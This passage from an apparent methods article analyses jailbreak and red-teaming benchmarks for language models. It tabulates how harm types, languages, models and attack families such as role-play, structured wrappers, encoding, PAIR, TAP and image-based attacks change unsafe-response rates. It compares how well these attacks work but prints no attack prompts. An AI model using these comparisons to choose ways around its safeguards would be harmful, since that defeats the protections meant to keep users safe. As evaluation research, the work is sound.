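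Publishing the rates also guards against misreading the coefficients. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes*, a 2022 review of clinical trials, found that at least 39 of 41 articles using nonlinear models misinterpreted their interaction terms.

Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) translated the 363 scenarios into Mexican Spanish for *Same Model, Different Weakness*. They report an odds ratio of 0.45 for role-play in Spanish and interpret it as a loss of effectiveness. However, their tables show that the ratio compares role-play with the strategy of adding noise to the prompt. The odds of success were 3.21 times as high for role-play as for noise in English and 1.46 times as high in Spanish, and 1.46 ÷ 3.21 is about 0.45. Role-play's advantage over noise therefore shrank in Spanish, which could happen even if role-play's own success rate had stayed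 the same.

Log-odds are also hard to use with very safe models. A rate of zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so an ordinary regression can't estimate its effect, though differences in percentage points can still be calculated. In *Lumen-bench*, a 2026 benchmark of tool-calling models, three models had no harmful outcomes and dropped out of the regression, which left 27, so the safest models had no influence on the result. A Bayesian analysis can keep them by assuming in advance that enormous effects are unlikely, as Ford and colleagues do, but the estimates for those models then depend partly on that assumption.

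### Why seed requests are a sample

A tester who writes 20 fraud requests usually wants to know about fraud in general, but this generalization can easily go wrong. *Can We Count on LLMs?*, a 2024 paper on claims about GPT-4, retells a thought experiment in which one researcher picks some nouns and verbs, tests people on them, and finds that nouns score higher. A second researcher picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results are statistically significant because each researcher tested plenty of people, but neither tested enough words to generalize about nouns and verbs. The psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973.

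An effect is fixed when the researcher is interested in its particular levels, such as fraud or role-play, and random when its levels are a sample from a larger population, as seed requests are. Treating seeds as random means estimating how much they vary and including that variation in the uncertainty of every result. It also assumes that the seeds resemble the wider population. If three experts wrote them all in the same formal style, the results apply only to requests of that kind.

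Seeds vary a great deal in how likely they are to produce an unsafe response. Ford and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 1.74 in log-odds between prompts in their model of attack success. If a typical seed has a 15% chance of an unsafe response, a seed one standard deviation above it has a chance of about 50%, and one standard deviation below, about 3%. The average over all such seeds is about 24%, above the typical seed's 15%, because easy seeds raise the average more than hard ones lower it.

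Repeating the same requests does little to reduce this uncertainty. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, a 2026 test in Indian languages, collected 23,874 responses from four models to many versions of 199 harmful prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.45, so the full set gives about as much information on the overall rate as 440 responses to 440 different prompts.

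NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate, so its margin of error is wider. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A tester should therefore say whether a 30% rate describes only the 20 fraud requests tested or similar fraud requests in general.

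A tester comparing methods can remove much of the variation by using the same seeds for each. A seed's effect appears in the equation for both its plain form and its role-play form, so subtracting one log-odds from the other cancels it. With different seeds, the effects don't cancel. If a tester uses ten seeds for plain asking and ten others for role-play, a standard deviation of 1.74 means that chance differences between the two sets will typically make the odds differ by a factor of about two. Role-play's effect on harm B, a factor of 1.24, would be too small to detect.

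In Ford and colleagues' results, the comparison that reuses the same prompts has the narrower interval. They compared role-play with noise in English using different prompts for each strategy, and found an odds ratio of 3.14 (95% interval 1.54 to 6.04). They used the same prompts in both languages to estimate how that ratio changes between English and Spanish, and the interval for the change is 0.36 to 0.56. This second interval is probably too narrow. Nine annotators rated each response, but the statistical model has terms only for the prompt and the annotator, not for the individual response, so it treats the nine ratings of a response as more independent than they are.

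A tester can't use the same seeds for two harms, since a request for a fake review can't also be a request for a slur. Comparisons between harms therefore always depend partly on which seeds the tester happened to write. The interaction between harm and elicitation method depends less on the choice of seeds. It compares the effect of changing the method on fraud seeds with the effect on harassment seeds, and each seed's own difficulty cancels out when the methods are compared on the same seed.

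The cancellation is complete only if a method shifts every seed of a harm by the same amount. Role-play might work very well on two fraud requests and do nothing for the other eighteen. To measure this variation directly, a tester needs several responses for each seed under each method. With only one, a seed on which role-play reliably works looks the same as a seed on which it worked once by chance. *DEPART* leaves out its three-way interaction because, with one observation per combination, the term could not be separated from noise. A tester with one response per seed under each method can still compute the change for each seed and base the margin of error on how much those changes vary. If two fraud requests account for nearly all of the increase, the margin will be wide.

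## How attacks change the ranking of harms in the MLCommons benchmark

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, from October 2026, gives unsafe-response rates for eleven harm types with and without attacks, using the same seed requests, so readers can calculate how much the effect of an attack varies with the harm. Without attacks, violent crimes had the lowest unsafe-response rate, about a thirteenth of the rate for sexual content, but under attack the two rates were within one percentage point of each other.

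### How the test works

The benchmark has 264 seed requests, 24 for each harm. Maple and colleagues sent each seed unchanged to eight language models, which gave 192 plain responses per harm. They then rewrote the seeds using jailbreaks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and sent these versions to the same models with the same settings. Each prompt was a single message with no earlier conversation. If all eleven attacks in the analysis were applied to every seed and tested on every model, there were 2,112 attacked responses per harm, so the plain rates are based on far fewer responses than the attacked rates.

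All eight models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The team chose the most downloaded chat models in one hosting company's catalogue, with at most one per vendor in each of two size classes. The three smaller models are Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The five larger are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. The results may not apply to closed models, which the team left out partly because their terms of service may forbid adversarial testing.

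An automated scorer rates each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. Enablement measures practical help, and Legitimization measures whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable. On Legitimization, a response that condemns the behaviour gets 0, and one that endorses it or carries out the request as a routine task gets 2. For nine of the harms, a response is unsafe if it scores 2 on either scale. For privacy and sexual content, only the Enablement score counts.

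### Rates by harm

The last column of the table divides the odds of an unsafe response under attack by the odds in plain form.

| Harm type | Plain | Under attack | Resilience gap (points) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 | 12.6 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 | 5.7 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 | 3.2 |
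| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 | 2.6 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 | 2.6 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 | 1.9 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 | 1.8 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 | 1.3 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | 0.84 |
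| Overall | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 | 1.8 |

Attacks changed the ranking of harms considerably, and the correlation between the rankings with and without attacks is about 0.5. Sexual content had the highest rate of unsafe responses without attacks but the seventh highest with them. Suicide and self-harm fell from joint fourth to tenth, while indiscriminate weapons rose from tenth to sixth. Hate and privacy stayed near the top.

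The rates also moved closer together. They span almost 19 points in plain form and about 8 under attack, so the exact order under attack doesn't mean much. For example, the attacked rates for violent crimes and sex-related crimes differ by only a fifth of a point. The more important change is that violent crimes no longer stand out as safe. A developer who had only the plain rates would probably improve the safeguards for violent crimes last, but the attacked rates give little reason to do so.

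The overall gap of 7.57 points is an average of gaps that varied widely across both models and harms. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero (three of them had negative gaps). The increases in the table therefore come mostly from the smaller models, and the new ranking may describe those models better than the larger ones. Maple and colleagues treat the difference between smaller and larger models as preliminary because they tested so few systems.

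One of the smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B, may also look weaker than it is. The team used it to help generate one of the attacks and to choose settings for the others, and noticed the overlap only after running the tests. Dropping the attack it helped generate would lower Qwen's attacked rate by less than 10 points and the pooled rate by about 1 point at most. These changes are too small to explain the pattern across harms.

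### Percentage points and odds

The percentage-point gaps differ between harms, but they would differ even if attacks multiplied the odds by the same amount for every harm.

For violent crimes, attacks raise the odds of an unsafe response from 0.016 (1.56 ÷ 98.44) to 0.200 (16.67 ÷ 83.33), a factor of about 12.6. For hate, the odds rise from 0.215 to 0.279, a factor of 1.3. For sexual content, they fall from 0.255 to 0.215, a factor of 0.84. If attacks had the same effect on every harm in log-odds, these factors would be equal. They differ widely, so harm and attack still interact on the log-odds scale.

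A stricter requirement is that the interaction should remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of the rates. The comparison between violent crimes and hate doesn't meet this requirement, because the rate for violent crimes stops rising at 16.67% and the rate for hate starts at 17.71%. A scale that stretched the upper range enough would make the rise for hate look larger. The comparison between violent crimes and suicide meets the requirement, because the rise for suicide, from 14.06% to 16.05%, lies entirely within the rise for violent crimes. Both results assume that the rates in the table are exact.

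### Three responses out of 192

The 1.56% for violent crimes is 3 unsafe responses out of 192. Wilson's method, a standard choice for small counts, gives a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 4.5%. If the attacked rate is held at 16.67%, the odds ratio is about 38 at the low end of that interval and about 4 at the high end, so the odds ratio of 12.6 is very imprecise.

The same method gives an interval of 13.0% to 23.7% for hate, which had 34 unsafe responses. The corresponding odds ratios are between about 0.9 and 1.9, all well below 4. Based on these intervals, attacks have a larger effect on violent crimes than on hate.

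Sexual content prompts in plain form drew 39 unsafe responses, and the interval for their unsafe rate runs from 15.2% to 26.6%. The rate under attack, 17.67%, falls inside this range, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance. Still, attacks do not appear to have raised the rate by much.

These intervals are too narrow because they treat the 192 responses as independent. The responses come from eight models answering the same 24 seeds, and an easy seed can get an unsafe response from several models. If responses to the same seed had a correlation of 0.45, as in the test in Indian languages, the 192 responses would be equivalent to about 46 independent ones. The interval for violent crimes would then reach about 10%. That is still below the attacked rate, but with a plain rate of 10% the odds ratio would be only 1.8, which is within the range for hate. Having more attacked responses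 doesn't solve this problem, because they come from the same 24 seeds.

Violent crimes and sexual content have the most extreme results of the eleven harms, and extreme results are usually partly luck. A chance error in the plain rate changes the gap by the same amount in the opposite direction. If violent crimes had drawn 8 unsafe responses to plain prompts instead of 3, the plain rate would be 2.6 points higher and the gap 2.6 points smaller. MLCommons could calculate better intervals by repeatedly resampling whole seeds, keeping the plain and attacked responses to each seed together.

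### How the team chose the seeds

The seeds came from about 12,000 public practice prompts for the MLCommons safety benchmark. Maple and colleagues ran these prompts on twelve systems and kept those that at least two systems answered unsafely. For each harm, they ranked these by how many systems had answered safely and took the top 75. Two people then chose 24 of the 75, preferring short, direct requests that would be easy to rewrite as attacks.

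A prompt that never gets an unsafe response may not be asking for anything harmful, and a prompt that almost always gets one leaves little room for an attack to increase the rate of unsafe responses. These were good reasons for the procedure, but it selects seed prompts partly by outcome, which affects what the rates mean.

During screening, every seed had an unsafe-response rate of at least 2 in 12, or 16.7%. In the benchmark, the plain rate for violent crimes was less than a tenth of that minimum. The eight models in the benchmark may have been safer than the twelve used for screening. Some of the drop is probably also due to chance, because selecting prompts that got unsafe responses during screening would include some that rarely get them. The plain rates for hate, privacy and sexual content stayed slightly above 16.7%, so the screening was a much better guide for those harms.

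The MLCommons team collected new responses to the plain prompts for the benchmark, so luck in the screening doesn't directly inflate the resilience gap. This is an advantage over the attack set in SALAD-Bench, where Li and colleagues kept attacked prompts because they had already worked. The MLCommons team also chose its attack settings by how often they worked, but it tested them on separate requests that don't count towards the results.

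Selection can still change the comparison between harms. If models refuse nearly every request about violent crime, the filter discards most of those requests, and the few it keeps are unusual. If models often comply with requests for sexual content, the ranking step favours the requests they handle best. Both effects bring the plain rates closer together, so the difference between these harms may be even larger for ordinary requests.

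It's harder to guess how selection affects the gaps. A request about violent crime that sometimes succeeds without an attack may also be more likely than a typical one to succeed with an attack. The gap of 15.11 points would then overstate how much attacks matter for violent crimes in general. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that their seeds are not a random sample of each harm.

### Room to rise and room to fall

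Maple and colleagues also warn that harms with high plain rates "have less room to move", but taken literally this explains very little, because sexual content started at 20.31% and could have risen by almost 80 points. Even as a share of the available room, the rises differed, at about 15% for violent crimes and 5% for hate.

Attacks can also make responses safer, which is a more serious problem. A model may fail to interpret a request in code, or it may recognise a jailbreak and refuse a request it would have answered in plain form. Harms with many unsafe responses to plain requests have more responses that can become safe in this way.

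Suppose that attacks turn 16% of safe responses unsafe and 63% of unsafe responses safe, regardless of the harm. The expected rate under attack is then:

attacked rate = 0.16 × plain safe rate + 0.37 × plain unsafe rate

This gives 16.3% for violent crimes, 19.7% for hate and 20.3% for sexual content. The gaps would be about 15, 2 and 0 points, compared with actual gaps of 15.11, 4.08 and −2.64. The two percentages come from fitting a straight line to the eleven harms, so the match doesn't prove that attacks work this way. But the calculation shows that gaps can be very unequal even when attacks affect safe responses in the same way for every harm.

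This fits the explanation from Maple and colleagues, who argue that a low plain rate leaves more refusals for attacks to bypass, and that attacks disguise requests so that models no longer recognise them. On this view, violent crimes have the largest gap because models refused most of the plain requests, and the safeguards against violent crime needn't be more fragile than the others. Counting how many responses changed from safe to unsafe, and how many changed the other way, for each harm would test this.

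The plain rate can't explain all the differences under attack, though. Intellectual property and suicide had the same plain rate, 27 unsafe responses out of 192, but under attack intellectual property rose to 22.66% and suicide only to 16.05%. The subject of the request may account for this, but each harm has only 24 seeds, and a few unusual ones could produce a difference of that size. Hate and privacy also had the same plain rate as each other, and under attack they ended up about one percentage point apart.

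The scoring rules may also contribute. If a jailbreak gets a model to play a character who approves of violence, the response can count as unsafe for Legitimization alone, even if it contains no useful instructions. An approving tone can't make a response unsafe for privacy or sexual content, which have two of the four smallest gaps. The scorer's mistakes could also differ between harms, or between plain and attacked responses.

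### The same harms in the 2025 release

An earlier release offers a partial check. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5 of the benchmark, which used 1,200 seeds, 12 harms and 39 open-weight systems. They applied every attack to every seed. They report the share of safe responses, which converts to these unsafe-response rates:

| Harm type | Plain, v0.5 | Under attack, v0.5 | Odds multiplied by, v0.5 | Odds multiplied by, v1.0 |
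|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.1% | 36.8% | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 20.1% | 43.6% | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Violent crimes | 24.8% | 44.2% | 2.4 | 12.6 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 26.1% | 41.3% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content | 40.7% | 47.1% | 1.3 | 0.84 |

Hate and violent crimes have swapped places in the ranking. In 2025 hate had the largest resilience gap of any harm, at 25.7 points, while the gap for violent crimes was 19.3 points, close to the average of 19.8, so the claim that attacks matter most for violent crimes doesn't hold across the two releases. The models, seeds, attacks and scorer all changed between releases, and we can't tell from the published rates which change was responsible.

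The ranking was also more stable in 2025. Sexual content had the highest unsafe-response rate both with and without attacks, and violent crimes moved only from third to second. Every harm except sexual content had a gap within 6 points of the average. Goel and colleagues concluded that no small group of harms accounted for the overall decline in safety.

In both releases, the harm with the lowest plain rate had the largest gap, and sexual content, which had the highest plain rate, had the smallest. Attacks also reduced the spread of rates across harms by more than half, from about 30 points to 13 in 2025 and from 19 to 8 in 2026.

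Goel and colleagues found something similar in a small test with images, which used five systems, five harm categories and two attacks. Suicide and self-harm had the lowest plain rate, 6.75%, and the largest gap, 29.9 points. Violent crimes had the highest plain rate, 26%, and the smallest gap, 13.6 points. Together, these results are decent evidence that a harm's plain rate is a poor guide to its rate under attack, but much weaker evidence about which harms attacks will affect most.

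### Rates by attack category

The type of attack made a larger difference than the type of harm. In version 1.0, the mean unsafe-response rates by attack category were:

| Attack category | Unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas, which put the request in a structured format | 32.8% |
| Encoding and Unicode tricks, direct overrides, and both kinds of perturbation | 12.0% to 14.9% |

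The overall plain rate was 11.08%, so role-play added about 25 points, while the four categories in the last row added between 1 and 4 points each. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks work better when they make the request look legitimate or give the model a structure to fill in than when they only change the surface of the text. They also note that the rates for encoding may be low because the models couldn't read the request, in which case a more capable model might fail more often.

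With differences this large, the rate for each harm depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Adding several more role-play attacks would probably widen the overall gap even if the models didn't change. Goel and colleagues made the same observation in 2025 about results in which two attacks had much larger effects than the rest and the weaker ones lowered the average.

The tables for version 1.0 give the rate for each harm averaged over attacks, and the rate for each attack category averaged over harms, but not the rate for violent crimes under role-play. If the effects of harm and attack were additive, that rate would be 16.67 + 35.7 − 18.65, or about 34%, but the same averages are compatible with very different figures. Violent crimes could average 16.67% because all eleven attacks succeeded about a sixth of the time, or because one attack always succeeded and the other ten averaged 8.3%.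 In the second case, a developer should concentrate on the one attack that always succeeded.

Comparing attacked requests with plain ones shows that the effect of attacks as a group varied by harm in this test. It doesn't show whether a weakness to role-play is general or limited to certain subjects, because that would require a rate for each harm under each kind of attack.

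## Studies that vary content, technique, language and modality together

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each attack elicits each harm from language models acting as mental-health counsellors. Its tables cover seven harms, several attacks and eight models. One harm is the most frequent under one attack and the least frequent under another.

### Harms and attacks in simulated counselling

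The harms in this test are things a counsellor might do to a client, such as blaming them or encouraging them to depend on the counsellor. A language model plays the client, using one of 58 clinical profiles, and tries to steer the conversation towards a chosen harm. A judge model rates the severity of the result from 1 to 5, and a rating of 2 or higher counts as a successful attack.

The client doesn't have to ask for anything harmful, so there is no plain seed request. Lee and colleagues used the nearest equivalent, a set of starting prompts aimed at each harm, once without refinement. They compared these prompts with their full method, which refines them over several rounds, and with three existing attacks. PAIR rewrites a single message in response to a judge's scores, TAP searches many branches of single messages and prunes the weak ones, and X-Teaming plans a whole conversation.

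These are the average success rates over the eight models, leaving out PAIR:

| Harm | Starting prompts | TAP | X-Teaming | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | 44% | 38% | 37% | 88% |
| False statements | 47% | 17% | 83% | 90% |
| Blaming | 67% | 1% | 80% | 95% |
| Gaslighting | 70% | 8% | 93% | 96% |
| Dismissing the client's feelings | 73% | 0.4% | 76% | 97% |
| Treating normal feelings as illness | 87% | 0.8% | 99.7% | 97% |
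| Encouraging dependence | 95% | 0.9% | 98% | 99% |

TAP and X-Teaming elicited toxic language about equally often, but that rate was the highest of any harm under TAP and the lowest under X-Teaming. The pattern was consistent across models, with toxic language ranking first under TAP in seven of the eight and last under X-Teaming in all eight.

The ranking of the attacks changes less. X-Teaming beat TAP by 66 to 99 percentage points on six of the harms. On toxic language the two scored the same on average, with TAP ahead on three models and X-Teaming on five. X-Teaming's advantage was therefore about 97 points larger for dependence than for toxic language.

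PAIR would add another reversal, since its average rates are higher than X-Teaming's for toxic language and false statements but not for the other five harms. However, its overall rate for Llama 3.1 is 51.6%, while its lowest rate for any single harm with that model is 63.1%. An average can't be lower than all the numbers in it, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

Refusals don't explain why TAP's success rate varied by harm. MiniMax M2.5 refused about 1% to 2% of TAP's prompts whatever the harm, but TAP's success rate with that model ranged from 0.5% for dismissing feelings to 69% for toxic language. The model usually answered, but its answer usually didn't contain the harm the attacker wanted. One possible reason is that an insult takes a single reply, whereas dependence builds up over a conversation. But PAIR also sends single messages, and its published success rate for dependence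 is 81%, so this explanation works only if PAIR's figures are the ones at fault.

The interaction may therefore reflect what each attack can draw out more than gaps in the models' safeguards. The exact rates also depend heavily on the judge, because a second judge model agreed with the first on only 41% to 62% of decisions, depending on the counsellor.

### Attacks and models in tests with images

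In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested every combination of nine risk categories and eight attacks on models that accept both images and text. They chart the results for each combination and observe that attacks succeeded consistently more often in certain categories. This suggests a more stable ranking of harms than in the counselling study. Their tables break the results down by attack and model instead, and the ranking of attacks changes a great deal between models.

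For example, an attack called MML disguises the request so that the model has to decode it, while FigStep shows the words of the request in an image. On Gemma 3, MML succeeded 54.7% of the time and FigStep 28.3%. On DeepSeek-VL2, MML succeeded 0.3% of the time and FigStep 44.5%. The size of the interaction is:

(54.7 − 28.3) − (0.3 − 44.5) = 70.6 percentage points

DeepSeek-VL2 probably failed to decode MML's prompts. Its responses averaged 1.2 out of 5 for how well they addressed the request. Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted most of the attacks, averaged about 2.3 on the same prompts, so a score near 1 looks more like confusion than refusal. A version of DeepSeek-VL2 that was better at decoding the prompts could easily do worse on this safety test, because it would understand the harmful requests well enough to answer them.

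The averages don't show any of this. Five of the attacks (FigStep, MML, CS-DJ, HIMRD and JOOD) look fairly similar in strength, with average success rates of 18% to 28% over the ten models in the main results, but the rates for individual models run from 0.3% to 54.7%.

### English and Spanish, text and images

Ford and colleagues varied language and modality together. They sent 363 scenarios to four models, as text and with an image, in English and in Mexican Spanish. Nine native speakers rated each of the 5,808 responses, giving 52,272 ratings. A rating above "not at all harmful" counts as a successful attack.

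| Model | English | Spanish | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% | −18.5 |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% | +4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% | −6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% | +0.1 |

Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English, and Qwen Omni was the most vulnerable in Spanish. Attack success was about 5 points lower in Spanish on average. GPT-5's change was fairly close to that average, but the other three models' changes were far from it.

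Different people rated the responses in the two languages, so the effect of language is mixed with the effect of the raters. Ford and colleagues argue that if the Spanish raters had been more lenient, the rates for all four models would have moved in the same direction. This is right, but the two groups could still have disagreed about kinds of answer that one model gives more often than another. Bilingual raters who scored responses in both languages would help to settle this.

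Ford and colleagues also report that role-play lost more effectiveness in Spanish than any other technique did, but their odds ratio of 0.45 compares it only with adding noise. Role-play's advantage in odds over the other four named techniques shrank by 13% to 26%. Role-play therefore does seem to have become less effective relative to the other techniques, but by much less than 0.45 suggests.

Prompts that paired a harmful picture with an innocent caption had a larger advantage over prompts that embedded text in a picture in Spanish (odds ratio 2.19) than in English (1.38). But image prompts as a whole succeeded less often in Spanish (22.0%, against 26.7% in English), so harmful pictures may only have lost less effectiveness than other image attacks. Ford and colleagues conclude that safeguards against verbal and visual attacks work through distinct mechanisms. This would explain the pattern,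 but success rates alone are weak evidence about what happens inside a model.

Each scenario used only one technique, so the study didn't cross harm with technique and can't show whether role-play works better for disinformation than for crime. It crossed language with three broad harm categories (illegal activities, disinformation and unethical behaviour), but the differences between the categories were too uncertain to rank them. In English, the odds of success for illegal activities were 0.82 times those for disinformation (95% interval 0.50 to 1.35), and in Spanish they were 0.66 times (0.40 to 1.07).

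In the earlier English-only study, Van Doren and Ford collected 47,408 ratings of responses from older models in the same four families. They fitted a mixed model, a regression that allows for differences between individual prompts and raters, and found that both the AI model and the modality mattered. Text-only prompts succeeded slightly more often than prompts combining text with images (35.0% against 30.3%). This average combined two large effects in opposite directions, with GPT-4o much more vulnerable to text (30.1% against 8.4%) and Qwen VL Plus more vulnerable to images (45.4% against 31.9%).

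In the next generation, both differences had shrunk to less than two points in English. The four model families ranked in the same order as before. A developer could reasonably have used the old results to guess which family would be weakest, but not to decide whether to concentrate on text or images.

### General and specific instructions to attackers

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested whether the instructions given to attackers affect what they find. They had a language model rewrite each of five real sets of instructions for three domains of harm and three levels of specificity. The first level names only the domain, such as physical harm. The second names a subdomain, such as loss of life, and the third adds one particular harm within that subdomain.

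This produced 45 sets of instructions. An attacker model used each set to write 100 prompts, refined them, and sent them to five models whose weights anyone can download. Of the 22,500 results, 20,812 were usable.

| Domain | Domain only | Subdomain | One particular harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

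More specific instructions lowered the success rate for autonomy and physical harms. For psychological harms, the rate fell and then rose by seven points, ending higher than it began. Averaged over the three domains, specificity changed the success rate by about two points, which obscures the rise for psychological harms.

Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm triggers refusals in well-guarded models. Their figures for one of these models, GLM-5.2, only partly support this. The success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% to 5.1% when the instructions named the subdomain, but naming a particular poison did not lower it further (5.3%).

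The main weakness of the design is that each domain has only one particular harm at the highest level, so specificity and the choice of harm change together. The rise for psychological harm might come from the specific instructions, or the chosen harm might just be easy to elicit. Testing several particular harms in each domain would separate these explanations.

It's also unclear whether the instructions affected the attacker or the target. The target never saw them, so a low rate could mean that the target refused more often or that the attacker wrote worse prompts.

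The team's regression doesn't test whether the effect of specificity differs between domains, because it has a term for specificity and a separate baseline for each domain, but no term for combinations of the two. The significant effect of specificity (p < 0.001) is an average across domains, and it doesn't describe psychological harm. The main findings held when the team used a frontier model as the attacker, and also when the team used one as the target.

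### Interactions and main effects compared

The published rates can be used to estimate how large these interactions are relative to the main effects. For a grid of rates with two factors, the total variation is the sum of the squared differences between each cell and the overall average. Part of it comes from differences among the first factor's averages, part from differences among the second factor's averages, and the rest is the interaction.

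| Study | First factor | Second factor | Due to first | Due to second | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | TAP or X-Teaming | 7 harms | 82% | 2% | 16% |
| Jia and colleagues | 5 attacks | 10 models | 6% | 45% | 49% |
| Ford and colleagues | 2 languages | 4 models | 4% | 86% | 10% |
| Feffer and colleagues | 3 levels of specificity | 3 domains | 7% | 64% | 28% |

In all four studies, the interaction is larger than the smaller of the two main effects, usually by a wide margin. In the counselling study, it accounts for about eight times as much variation as harm type does. Averaging the rates for TAP and X-Teaming makes the seven harms look nearly alike, at 38% to 50%, because harms with high rates under one attack tend to have low rates under the other.

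The shares depend on which levels the researchers chose. The choice of attack accounts for most of the variation in the first row because TAP and X-Teaming differ greatly in strength. With two attacks of similar strength, the other terms would have larger shares. The shares also depend on the use of percentage points, and some of each interaction will be due to chance. Only the first row crosses a range of harms with different attacks, so it bears most directly on harm and method, but its rates come from a judge model whose verdicts often differed from another model's.

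*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. The paper compares two places for these instructions. The place alone explained almost none of the variation in attack success, while the combination of model and place explained much more. The combination of model and planted task explained more still, so the content of the attack mattered to different degrees in different models.

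### Rankings that stay the same

Other results support simpler tests, because some harms remain weak points when the language, the attack or the model changes. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) has the largest grid of this kind, with about 15,000 prompts across 32 harm categories in each of five languages. Requests about propaganda and cannabis led to unsafe responses across models and languages.

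For Mistral Small, propaganda, cannabis and tobacco were among the weakest categories in all five languages, although their order changed. For Llama 3 8B, the unsafe-response rate for propaganda was between 29% and 54% in every language, while the overall rate never exceeded 5%. A tester with only the English results for either model would have correctly expected propaganda to be a problem in the other four languages.

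Some exceptions are large. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe responses to 32% of the tax-crime prompts in Italian, but to no more than 7% in German, Spanish or French. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses to 45% of propaganda prompts in English and to between 2% and 7% in the other languages, so for that model, the category Friedrich and colleagues describe as consistently unsafe was mainly a problem in English. The prompts were machine translations and the models are now old, but the results clearly include some weaknesses that persist across languages and others that appear mainly in one.

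The counselling study also found some agreement between methods. The starting prompts and X-Teaming both elicited toxic language least often, and both succeeded most often on dependence and on treating normal feelings as illness. Their rankings of the seven harms have a correlation of 0.71, compared with −0.82 for the starting prompts and TAP. The full method produces the same ranking as the starting prompts, but this is weaker evidence that the ranking is stable because the method builds on those prompts.

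In Ford and colleagues' study, techniques ranked nearly the same in English and Spanish. Role-play came first, then priming the model's response, then persuasion, and telling the model to ignore its instructions came last. Only noise and attempts to suppress refusals changed places. A tester choosing techniques for Spanish could have relied on the English ranking, although the size of each technique's advantage changed.

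*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that changes in a model's operating conditions opened up new weaknesses in many of nine harm categories, but that categories involving direct threats to life were more resistant. This suggests that developers protect some subjects better than others and that the extra protection survives a change of conditions. That is in tension with the October MLCommons results, in which Maple and colleagues found that attacks narrowed the differences between hazards and raised the rate for violent crimes most.

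If weaknesses carry over between harms, testers could save effort by predicting some results instead of measuring them. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) tries to use models' behaviour on one category of harm to predict attack success on others. It first merges some small categories, including self-harm, which it combines with hate speech, so it can't show whether results differ between those two.

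Chance can also make a stable ranking look unstable. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied 17 attack methods to questions in 16 categories on eight models, an unusually complete grid at the time. Each category had ten questions, so one different answer changes the rate for a given model, attack and category by ten percentage points. Two harms with the same underlying rate would often swap places from one attack to the next. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the leading attack also depended on the scoring procedure, although the overall ranking of the models did not reverse.

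The ranking of harms can be stable across techniques even when harm and technique interact strongly. In the counselling study, toxic language had a lower success rate than false statements under both the starting prompts and X-Teaming, but the difference was 3 points under the starting prompts and 46 under X-Teaming. A developer could use the ranking to tell which of the two harms is easier to elicit, but would be wrong by more than 40 points if they used the first difference to predict the second.

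## Combinations that are never tested or never reported

Few published grids of harms and elicitation methods are complete, which makes predicting one cell from others more important. A grid may have no result for fraud requests written in cipher because nobody ran the test, or because someone ran it and kept the result private. The blank looks the same in both cases, but what a reader can conclude from it depends on the cause.

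| Cause | Example | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible or meaningless | A slur with no equivalent in the target language | There is no rate to estimate, so averages should leave the cell out |
| Possible but untested | An image attack on a hazard that testers tried only in text | Nothing directly, since any figure is a prediction from other cells |
| Tested but discarded | An attack whose responses the scorer couldn't judge | It depends on whether the reason for discarding the result is related to how the model behaved |
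| Tested but withheld | One named model's rate for weapons requests | The tester knows the rate, and published averages may limit what it could be |

These blanks are not evidence that a model is safe. A model with no recorded failures on weapons requests written in cipher may have refused them all or may never have been given any.

Many untested combinations of harm and method would be easy to test. In version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons covered 12 hazard categories with text but only 5 with images. At least seven hazards therefore have no result with images, although a tester could attach an image to a request for any of them. Testers also skip some combinations on purpose to save money.

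### Gaps in published research

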